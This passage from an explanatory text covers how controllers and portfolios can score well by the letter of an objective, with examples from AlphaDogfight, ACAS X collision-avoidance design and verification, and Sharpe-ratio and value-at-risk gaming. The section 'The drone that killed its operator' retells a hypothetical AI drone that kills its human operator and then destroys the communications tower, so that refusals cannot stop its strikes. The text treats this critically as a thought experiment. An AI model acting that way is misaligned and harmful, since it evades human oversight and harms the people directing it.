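A weight of 1 removes about three quarters of the squared movement and raises the squared tracking error by about a fifth. A weight of 10 nearly doubles the tracking error, and the further reduction in movement is much smaller. The designer's choice of weight depends on how much movement the hardware can tolerate.

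In real hardware, constant reversals heat motors, drain batteries and wear out gears and bearings. They can also shake the airframe at one of its natural frequencies. An actuator too slow to follow its commands adds a delay that can make a stable controller oscillate. A simulator that leaves out heat, wear and delay will not show these problems.

Mysore and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy for jerky commands on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They added two penalties during training, one for differences between successive commands and one for differences between commands given nearly identical measurements. The second penalty discourages the network from responding to noise. With the smoother controllers, the drone used almost 80% less power and still flew well. This suggests that the original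 controllers used most of their power on commands that counteracted each other.

A large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh these penalties, as with the overrun penalty in the braking example. An engineer who must rule out violent commands therefore has to limit their rate of change directly.

### AlphaDogfight and the missing rules

In air combat, most of what the simulator and the score left out concerned safety. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights with guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

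In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, Pope and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's second-placed entry, describe how the simulation scored damage without tracking individual bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone in front of its nose, two degrees across, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The cone is only about 100 feet wide at the far end.

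Heron's program won largely through accurate head-on attacks. If two aircraft fly toward each other at 400 knots each, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 to 500 feet in less than two seconds. Holding a target inside the cone for that long is very hard for a person, but a program correcting its aim many times a second has a much better chance. Once the aircraft are 500 feet apart, they will collide in about 0.4 seconds unless one of them turns away.

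Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks and require pilots to stay at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. The pilot had trained under those rules throughout his career, while the program had learned in a simulator where collisions killed nobody. A real gun can hit an approaching aircraft, so the program's tactic did not exploit the simulator as Feldt's overflow did. A pilot might accept the risk of a collision in war, but a commander might not want the tactic, because an air force that trained this way would lose aircraft and crews.

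The program also received the exact position and motion of its opponent at every moment, whereas the pilot had to follow the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. In a real fight, both would depend on eyesight and imperfect sensors. The 5–0 score therefore shows that a learned controller can maneuver and aim extremely well in a simulated fight, but it is poor evidence about who would win a real one.

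### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put learned controllers into the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. The agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive maneuvers and moving on to nose-to-nose passes. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

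Because the opponent was real, the agent had to follow the training rules, so safe flying became part of the task. The engineers also had to keep revising the software after it left the simulator. According to DARPA, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the agent off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

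This is much better evidence than the 2020 trials that a learned controller can fight at close range without endangering the other aircraft. It is weaker evidence of combat performance, because DARPA did not disclose who won. The agent also flew under limits and with pilots watching, so the safety record does not show how it would have behaved by itself.

Later flights moved from gunfights to long-range combat, where the pilots cannot see each other. Saab announced in June 2025 that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E fighter in such exercises, including one against a real Gripen D. The agent maneuvered the aircraft and signaled to the pilot when to fire. Long-range combat avoids most of the danger of collision but depends more on uncertain sensor data, which AlphaDogfight had left out.

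### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about a military AI that pursued its objective too literally is about a hypothetical system. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the society's published summary, a simulated drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator must approve each strike. When the operator refuses some strikes, the drone kills the operator. After its trainers deduct points for that, it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

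The story spread around the world within days. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The thought experiment illustrates a real problem. If the score counts only destroyed targets, anything that prevents a strike lowers it, including a human refusal. Deducting points for killing the operator discourages only one way of getting around that refusal.

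The story also depends on assumptions that its retellings rarely mention. For a drone to learn this behavior by trial and error, somebody would have to build a simulator in which the operator has a location, the drone can attack it, and the attack stops the refusals. Most importantly, the drone must be free to strike when it receives no instruction. If it needs an explicit order for every strike, it can no longer score after killing the operator or destroying the tower. Hamilton's account is therefore not evidence that a drone has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to do so, but it gives designers a reason to treat silence as a refusal.

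## What happened when an airliner's collision-avoidance rules were computed from costs?

Large airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off if one comes dangerously close. The established equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), follows rules that people wrote. Its successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculates from a list of costs and a model of how aircraft move. In simulation, the first version tuned for everyday use was already much safer than TCAS II, but in one encounter it told the pilots to reverse direction ten times in 21 seconds. Its designers spent 15 months revising the costs to remove such behavior.

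### The rules people wrote

Work on collision-avoidance equipment began after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956. Congress made TCAS compulsory in the United States after another collision killed 82 people over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses its advice. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line, then estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it calculates what would happen if the pilots climbed or descended, allowing them five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

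Real pilots turn, level off and sometimes ignore instructions, so engineers added many special rules to this basic procedure. The rules did not cover every situation. In 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen, Germany, and TCAS told one to climb and the other to descend. The pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. TCAS could have prevented this by telling the other aircraft to climb instead, but its rules did not allow that. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

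TCAS also alerts too often. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision, and about half of the alerts recorded in the United States involve aircraft that are deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other. The rules are also slow to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last update, version 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

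### From a list of costs to a table of advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor in 2009. Much of the work took place at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), written there for the FAA, describes an early version of the approach.

They treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

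- A state describes the situation at one moment, including the aircraft's positions and speeds. ACAS X may need as many as 10 million states.
- The actions are the possible pieces of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", along with saying nothing.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after each action. They allow for pilots who respond late and for aircraft that change course.
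- The costs are large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, for telling the pilots to climb or descend faster, and for reversing the advice. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The computer finds the cheapest action in every state by working backward from the moment when the aircraft might collide. At that moment the cost is already known, because the aircraft have either come too close or they have not. One step earlier, the computer takes each action in turn and adds its immediate cost to the average cost of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. It records the cheapest action and its cost, then moves back another step. As a formula,

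V(s, t) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t − 1) ]

where V(s, t) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t steps left, C is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability of moving to state s′.

This procedure is called dynamic programming. The aircraft could follow more paths than there are particles in the universe, but the computer doesn't have to list them, because each step uses the totals from the step after it. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the best action. Because its sensors are imperfect, it uses several possible states and weights each by how likely it is.

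Unlike the evolutionary search that produced Feldt's braking programs, this procedure finds the best answer to the problem as stated, apart from small errors from dividing continuous quantities into steps. So if the advice is bad, the designers need to look at the costs or the model.

### A small case

Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and an alert removes 90% of the risk. If the risk is p, saying nothing costs p on average, while alerting costs 0.01 + 0.1p. Alerting is cheaper when 0.9p is greater than 0.01, so the system alerts when the risk is above about 1.1%. The threshold moves in proportion to the cost of an alert:

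| Cost of an alert | System alerts when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

The system never alerts if an alert costs 0.9 or more, even when a collision is certain, and it alerts at the slightest risk if an alert costs nothing. Flight Safety Foundation quotes Castle, a project member, as saying that the team could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, but that the system also had to suit everyday operations. A system that alerted all the time might not even be safe, because pilots might stop listening to it. According to *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013), TCAS alerts so often when aircraft land side by side on close parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advice.

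The backward calculation matters when the system can wait. Suppose two aircraft are at nearly the same height and the risk of collision is 2%. Alerting now has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.012. Nine times out of ten, the aircraft will have drifted apart a few seconds later and the risk will be zero. One time in ten, the risk will have risen to 20%, and an alert will then remove only 80% of it.

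The computer starts with the later decision. If the risk has risen to 20%, not alerting costs 0.20 and alerting costs 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so the system should alert. Waiting therefore costs 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on average, less than half the cost of alerting at once. Waiting also avoids nine alerts in ten, but it raises the chance of a near mid-air collision from 0.2% to 0.4%. Alerting at once has the lower total cost only if each alert costs less than about 0.0022.

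Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay when they plotted the best actions for a simplified version of ACAS X. When two level aircraft are at almost the same height, the system sometimes holds back an alert that it would give if their heights differed slightly more. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS never waits like this. The delay makes sense because the aircraft may drift apart without an alert, and advice to climb may need to be reversed if the other aircraft turns out to be above.

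The same plots show the simplified system behaving less sensibly in the last five seconds before a collision, when it gives no alert. In the model, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert that late has a cost and no benefit. A real pilot might respond sooner and avoid the collision, so the model used for ACAS X itself includes a wide range of response times.

### What pilots would have heard

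The designers judged each table on how safe it was, how much it would disrupt normal air traffic, and whether pilots would accept its advice. They tested safety on millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data. For disruption and pilot acceptance, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also inspected hundreds of individual encounters and tried the advice in a flight simulator. When someone noticed a new kind of bad advice, the team described it in general terms so a computer could count how often it occurred.

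Holland and colleagues report nine rounds of this work. In the first, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times more often than TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times, so the pilots would have heard repeated contradictory instructions, and the advice still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The system probably reversed so often because it makes a new decision every second. If a reversal costs 0.005 and a collision costs 1, reversing is worthwhile whenever it lowers the estimated risk of collision by more than half a percentage point. When two aircraft are at similar heights, small changes in the estimates could cause several reversals in a row.

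The designers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. An infinite cost works as a constraint because no reduction in risk can outweigh it. The change could cause harm in the rare encounter where a second reversal would have helped. TCAS's inability to reverse its advice contributed to the collision over Überlingen, although a single reversal would have been enough there.

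The first version also advised pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did. Crossing is sometimes the safest choice, such as when an aircraft is climbing too fast to level off below the other one. But pilots are reluctant to climb toward an aircraft above them, and the advice may contradict the controller's instructions. Many of these crossings turned into reversals when the system later calculated that crossing was no longer best. The designers adjusted the costs so that the system would advise crossing mainly when the vertical gap between the aircraft was closing quickly.

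The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend. That disrupts traffic more than telling pilots to level off, which they often intend to do anyway. The designers raised the cost of all alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. This replaced many instructions to climb or descend with gentler ones. The designers also added a small reward for ending an alert, to discourage unnecessarily long ones.

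In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS during parallel approaches. Two aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, but the model used to calculate the table did not include these approaches and treated the closeness as a sign of danger. Changing the costs was not enough to fix this, so the designers made a separate table for such procedures. Pilots can apply it to one chosen aircraft while the main table covers all other traffic. This variant is called ACAS Xo, and the main one for airliners is ACAS Xa.

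### How the revised tables compared with TCAS

By the ninth round, ACAS X did better than TCAS on nearly every measure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives results for a later version.

| Compared with TCAS | First round | Ninth round, 2013 | Later version, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | fewer | 59% fewer | 17% to 54% fewer |
| Alerts | fewer | 50% or 59% fewer | 52% fewer |
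| Reversals | nearly five times more | 65% or 68% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer | 51% fewer |

Holland and colleagues give two different figures for alerts and two for reversals, and don't explain why they differ. Their figure for near mid-air collisions compares the share of the original risk that remains with each system, which is 3.60% with TCAS and 1.48% with ACAS X.

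In one encounter in the 2012 paper, two aircraft were due to pass 500 feet apart. TCAS instructed the pilots to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, two seconds later to climb, and seven seconds after that to level off. ACAS X gave a single instruction, "do not descend", and the pilots were probably not planning to descend anyway.

ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure, telling pilots to climb or descend faster 6% more often. This follows from the costs, which favor gentle advice at first and stronger advice only if the danger grows. TCAS tends to start with strong advice and relax it later. In the recorded encounters, it told pilots to level off after a climb or descent more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

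The comparison of alert rates is probably biased toward ACAS X. TCAS had alerted in all the recorded encounters, so the data leave out occasions when TCAS did not alert but ACAS X might have. The designers also used those encounters to tune the costs, so some of the improvement may be specific to those encounters.

The safety advantage seems to have shrunk between 2013 and 2018, from 59% to about 20% on encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's model of US airspace. The designers may have given up some safety for other improvements, or the two tests may have used different assumptions about the aircraft and pilots. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

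Computing the table made revision much faster. The team completed nine rounds in 15 months, while the last TCAS update took nearly six years, although that included validation that ACAS X had yet to go through. But the designers still had to supply the knowledge that reversals confuse pilots and that parallel approaches are safe. They had learned this largely from decades of experience with TCAS, and they required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. Designers of an entirely new kind of controller would have no such record to compare it with.

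### Proving that advice is safe

Simulations can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead used mathematical proof to establish the positions and speeds at which a given piece of advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions. The model is called hybrid because it combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a new instruction.

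Such a proof can establish a result for every encounter that fits a given description, including ones that nobody has simulated. In a simple case, two aircraft are flying level at the same height on a collision course, and the system tells one of them to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds after five seconds and pulls up with an acceleration of a quarter of g, the aircraft will be 100 feet higher about 10.6 seconds after the alert. The advice therefore prevents a near mid-air collision if it comes at least that long before the aircraft would meet.

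It also depends heavily on what the other aircraft does. If that aircraft begins to climb at 600 feet per minute when the alert sounds, the advice must come at least 17.6 seconds early. If it climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, the first aircraft never gets above it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticizes earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for severely restricting how the other aircraft may maneuver, which limits how far their guarantees apply to real encounters. Platzer also co-wrote the earlier proof.

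Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the theorem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* with the advice in a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. Such a conflict is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean the costs or the model are wrong. To pass the proof, advice must work in every case the assumptions allow, while the ACAS X table minimizes average cost, so its advice may carry a very small risk in order to avoid many unnecessary alerts.

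### Searching for likely collisions

Lee and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to search for failures. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following advice. It received a large reward for causing a near mid-air collision. If it caused none, it lost more points the farther apart the aircraft had stayed. At every step, it also scored more for maneuvers that were common in real air traffic.

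The last part of the score is essential because a search that ignored probability could keep finding collisions that would never happen. Almost any two aircraft, for example, will collide if one suddenly dives at the other. Lee and colleagues wanted the most likely failures, because designers learn more about the real risk from those.

They tested a prototype of the ACAS X software supplied by the FAA in 100 encounters between two aircraft. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, it found 25 near collisions. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

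The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then looked for the worst plausible sequence of events, so the 18% and 25% figures do not measure how often ACAS X fails. The search might also have missed collisions, so the other encounters were not necessarily safe.

Several of the two-aircraft failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before one pilot responded. By the time that pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above and the climb brought the two closer together. Other failures involved pilots who first did the opposite of what ACAS X told them, or who suddenly climbed or dived toward an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered most of these sequences extremely rare. The designers could have prevented some of them by making ACAS X alert earlier, but it would then have given more unnecessary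 alerts.

The most important failure involved three aircraft. When two aircraft are in danger of colliding, their systems exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down. With three aircraft, each pair exchanges messages separately, and an aircraft may receive contradictory instructions from the other two. It then normally stays level while the other two climb or descend around it. In the cases the search found, all three received contradictory instructions, so they all followed the same advice and stayed at the same height. The developers already knew about the problem, which also affects TCAS, and were working on it.

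The team then searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They ran 2,700 searches and kept the ten best results from each. Of these 27,000 results, 28 were near mid-air collisions, which came from 10 of the searches. When the team looked for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39, from 22 searches. The number of searches is probably the better comparison, since several results from one search may be versions of the same encounter. ACAS X did better on both counts, but the numbers are small.

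Some of the ACAS X failures happened because the system tends to alert late. Waiting avoids unnecessary alerts, but it leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one example, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the collision by alerting earlier.

The simulator left out some things that matter in flight, so the search could not find failures that depend on them. Its sensors made no random errors, its pilots always followed the advice after a fixed delay, and it did not include the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft.

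### Checking the neural networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for large unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, but they can give different advice from the table. Because the inputs vary continuously, nobody can test every input.

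Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each of the 45 networks contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Once it is known which units pass on their input and which give zero, the rest of the calculation is simple algebra. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by first looking for a solution that may break the rules for some units, then correcting those units one at a time. It considers the two possibilities for a unit separately only when it has to.

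The researchers wrote ten statements that they expected to be true, such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn". For each one, Reluplex searched for an input that would make it false. It proved six statements for every network they tested. It proved another for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Checking that statement took about 110 hours of computing.

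Reluplex could not settle one of the remaining three statements in the time allowed. Another required a network either to give no alert or to continue advising a weak left turn, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this problem, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The last statement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable and revised the requirement rather than the controller.

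Reluplex can find faults that simulation would miss, but its results have limits. It used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues do not claim its proofs are completely reliable. It also tested an early prototype. The ten statements concern a network's advice, not whether an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Proving that would require combining the network with a model of how aircraft move, as in the work by Jeannin and colleagues.

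### Standards and service

RTCA, the US organization that develops aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for accepting it. The first attempts to build the equipment revealed further problems, and EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) corrected the European version of the standard.

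According to undated FAA slides, the agency's technical standard for ACAS Xa and Xo took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 it stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment under the old standard. The computed table had therefore become part of an approved standard, but the FAA had not yet certified any ACAS Xa equipment when the slides were written, so the approval does not show that airliners were using the table. The comparisons above between ACAS X and TCAS all come from simulation, so they cannot show how pilots respond to years of ACAS X advice.

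Europe was slower to allow the new system. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), a formal opinion from the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace. FlightGlobal reported in 2025 that an EU regulation would allow it from March 10. Aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at takeoff may now use either ACAS Xa or the existing version 7.1, so airlines need not replace their equipment.

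Other variants are for aircraft that cannot use TCAS, which requires the ability to climb at 2,500 feet per minute. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC, lists Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. In the United States, a bill introduced in February 2026 would require certain aircraft to carry collision-prevention technology. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, airlines, helicopter operators and private owners would face substantial costs for new equipment and its certification.

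## Why can the best-scoring portfolio or hedge be a bad one?

The designers of ACAS X could compare its advice with decades of experience with TCAS. Investors seldom have such a good check, because they cannot observe a portfolio's risk directly. They estimate it from past returns or a model, then reduce it to a number that a person or program can optimize. A portfolio can score well because its losses are too rare to affect the estimate. It can also score well because the evaluator counts profits that real trading would not produce, much as Feldt's braking programs benefited from forces that the simulator recorded as zero.

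### Two measures and one bet

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. The excess return is what the portfolio earns beyond a safe investment such as government bills, and the standard deviation measures how far returns typically differ from their average. Multiplying a monthly ratio by the square root of 12 gives an annual one.

A portfolio's value at risk is the loss it has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. A fund with a monthly 95% value at risk of $1 million should lose more than that in at most one month in twenty.

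A bet might gain 1% each month with probability 0.98 and lose 30% with probability 0.02. On average it earns 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38% a month, or about 4.6% a year. The standard deviation is 4.34% a month, so the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.30 if cash pays no interest. If cash pays 5% a year, the bet earns less than cash on average.

The chance that the bet goes 24 months without a loss is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. Every return in that record is 1%, so the standard deviation, which is the measure of risk, is zero. The Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation, so it is infinite. If the bet loses even once, the average return is negative and so is the ratio. No two-year record therefore gives a ratio close to the true figure of 0.30. Longer records help only slowly, since the chance of five years without a loss is still 30%.

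A monthly 95% value-at-risk limit does not restrict this bet, because the loss has a 2% probability and the measure excludes the worst 5% of outcomes. If borrowing were free, an optimizer that maximized average return under the limit could triple the bet. The tripled bet would gain 3% in most months and lose 90% in the others, and its value at risk would still be zero.

The limit can even discourage diversification. Suppose an investor splits the money equally among three independent bets of this kind. The average return stays the same, and a loss on one bet costs the portfolio about 9% instead of 30%. But the chance that at least one bet loses is 5.9%, just over the 5% threshold, so the value at risk rises from zero to 9.3%. Measuring the single bet over three months would also reveal its risk, because the chance of at least one loss would again exceed 5%. A monthly 99% limit would reveal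 it too, but an optimizer could then look for a bet with a 0.9% chance of losing.

### Selling insurance to raise the Sharpe ratio

The bet works like an insurer that collects small premiums and occasionally pays a large claim. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) found in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that a manager with no skill can maximize the Sharpe ratio with this kind of strategy.

They first showed that the Sharpe ratio can understate how good a strategy is. They imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in an industry would do better that year, and who bet on that half against the other. Using US stock returns from 1981 to 1999, they calculated that a portfolio of these bets across industries would have earned at least 46% every year and 64% on average. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because unusually good years count as risk in the ratio. The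 98/2 bet has a higher Sharpe ratio than this portfolio over any two years without a loss.

A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the highest returns in exchange for steady income, and selling options is a convenient way to do this. The seller collects a premium from the buyer. A call option gives the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, so the seller gives up gains above that price. A put option gives the buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, so the seller bears the losses below it.

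If a manager can trade a payoff for every possible outcome, the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio S has the excess return

xᵢ = m + (m / S²) × (1 − qᵢ / pᵢ), where S² = Σ qᵢ² / pᵢ − 1

in outcome i. Here m is the average excess return, pᵢ is the true probability of the outcome, and qᵢ is the probability that market prices imply. Insurance against a crash usually costs more than its true probability would justify, so q is greater than p in a crash, and the strategy loses most there. The 98/2 bet fits this formula. With no interest, its payoffs would be fair if the loss had a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%, so whoever takes the bet sells insurance priced at 3.2% against an event with a probability of 2%. Putting these two probabilities into the formula gives a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.088, the same as dividing 0.38 by 4.34.

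Goetzmann and colleagues also calculated how far a manager could raise the Sharpe ratio with ordinary options on a stock index. In one example, the index alone has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling 2.58 puts and 0.77 calls for each unit of the index raises it to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. The puts start to cost the manager money once the index has fallen 12%. Under the same pricing assumptions, a 30% fall in the index would cost this portfolio about three quarters of its value, and a 37% fall would wipe it out.

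The gain in the true ratio is modest, and the largest possible gain in this example falls from 18.6% with annual returns to 1.4% with monthly returns. A short record is the larger danger, because the premiums look like steady profit at little risk until a crash comes.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. According to a newspaper account, its manager said he could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund would lose money only if the stocks behind the options fell by more than 30%. The fund had apparently sold puts on US stock indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with it. The strategy closely resembles the 98/2 bet, though the options may not have caused the whole loss.

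The same four researchers then looked for a measure that managers could not game. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) starts from the observation that judging managers by a measure gives them a reason to game it. The version published in 2007 shows that a manipulation-proof measure exists under certain conditions and looks like the average of a power utility function over the return history. Such a function gives a monthly return r the value (1 + r)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ), where a higher ρ means a stronger dislike of losses.

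The score depends on how much the investor dislikes losses, which the Sharpe ratio does not take into account. The 98/2 bet is worth as much as a guaranteed gain of 0.11% a month with ρ = 2, and a guaranteed loss of 0.08% a month with ρ = 3. But a measure calculated from past returns cannot include a loss that has not happened yet. After 24 months without a loss, this measure would value the bet at a guaranteed gain of 1% a month, which is finite but still far too high.

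### What a value-at-risk limit leaves uninsured

Since January 1998, regulators have allowed large banks to use value at risk to set their reserves against market losses. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who treats value at risk as a constraint. The investor wants the best possible wealth at a future date, weighing gains against losses, but must finish at or above a floor with probability of at least 1 − α. For example, an investor who starts with $100 might have to finish the year with at least $90 in 99% of cases.

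The best strategy divides the possible outcomes into three regions. In good markets, the investor behaves much like someone with no limit. In moderately bad ones, the investor buys enough protection to finish at the floor. In the worst ones, which have a total probability of α, the investor buys no protection.

This happens because a dollar that arrives in a severe crash costs more to buy in advance, relative to its probability, than one that arrives in a mild downturn. The constraint limits only how often wealth falls below the floor, so the cheapest way to comply is to insure against the mild downturns and leave the crashes uninsured. Paying for that insurance leaves less money for the crashes, so the investor loses more in them than an investor with no limit would.

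That last effect is small. In the examples Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst outcomes were 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. They were often 2 to 10 times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under a limit on the expected size of losses below the floor, with a full range from about the same to 16 times as large. An expected-loss limit would also restrict the 98/2 bet, whose expected loss is 0.02 × 30% = 0.6% a month. Tripling the bet would triple that figure but would not change the value at risk.

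The constraint also affects how the investor trades before the final date. When prices have fallen and the investor is close to the boundary between the insured and uninsured outcomes, the best strategy may be to hold more stock than without a limit, because a recovery would lift wealth back to the floor. In Basak and Shapiro's model, if many investors do this, prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. They suggest this might help explain the large losses at some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they did not test this against those firms' trades.

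In their model, prices move without sudden jumps and the investor can adjust continuously. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds jumps and finds that they lead the investor to insure against the worst outcomes as well. This makes the value-at-risk constraint less perverse in a market with crashes, provided that the model includes them. An investor who underestimates the jumps will break the limit.

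### The best of a thousand backtests

A strategy can also score well by luck. A backtest tests a strategy on past prices, assuming the trader's own orders would not have moved them. A computer can run thousands of backtests in a day, and the more it runs, the better the luckiest result looks, a problem called backtest overfitting.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how large the effect is. Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. The annual ratio measured from one year of data will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Using daily instead of weekly returns does not narrow this spread. If a researcher tests N independent strategies of this kind, the best ratio will on average be about

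(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of values lies. With y years of data, the result must be divided by the square root of y.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio by luck, one year of data | Best ratio by luck, five years | Years of data that keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
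| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The formula is approximate, and the exact average for 1,000 strategies is about 3.2. An investor who saw only the winning backtest would probably think the strategy was excellent, but its expected future Sharpe ratio is zero.

A researcher can easily run many trials. One popular rule is to own a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, with m smaller than n. Letting m and n range up to 100 gives 4,950 versions. Many of them trade almost identically, so the number of independent trials is much smaller, and putting 4,950 into the formula would exaggerate the effect. The right number is hard to estimate, especially for an outsider, because analysts rarely report how many versions they tried.

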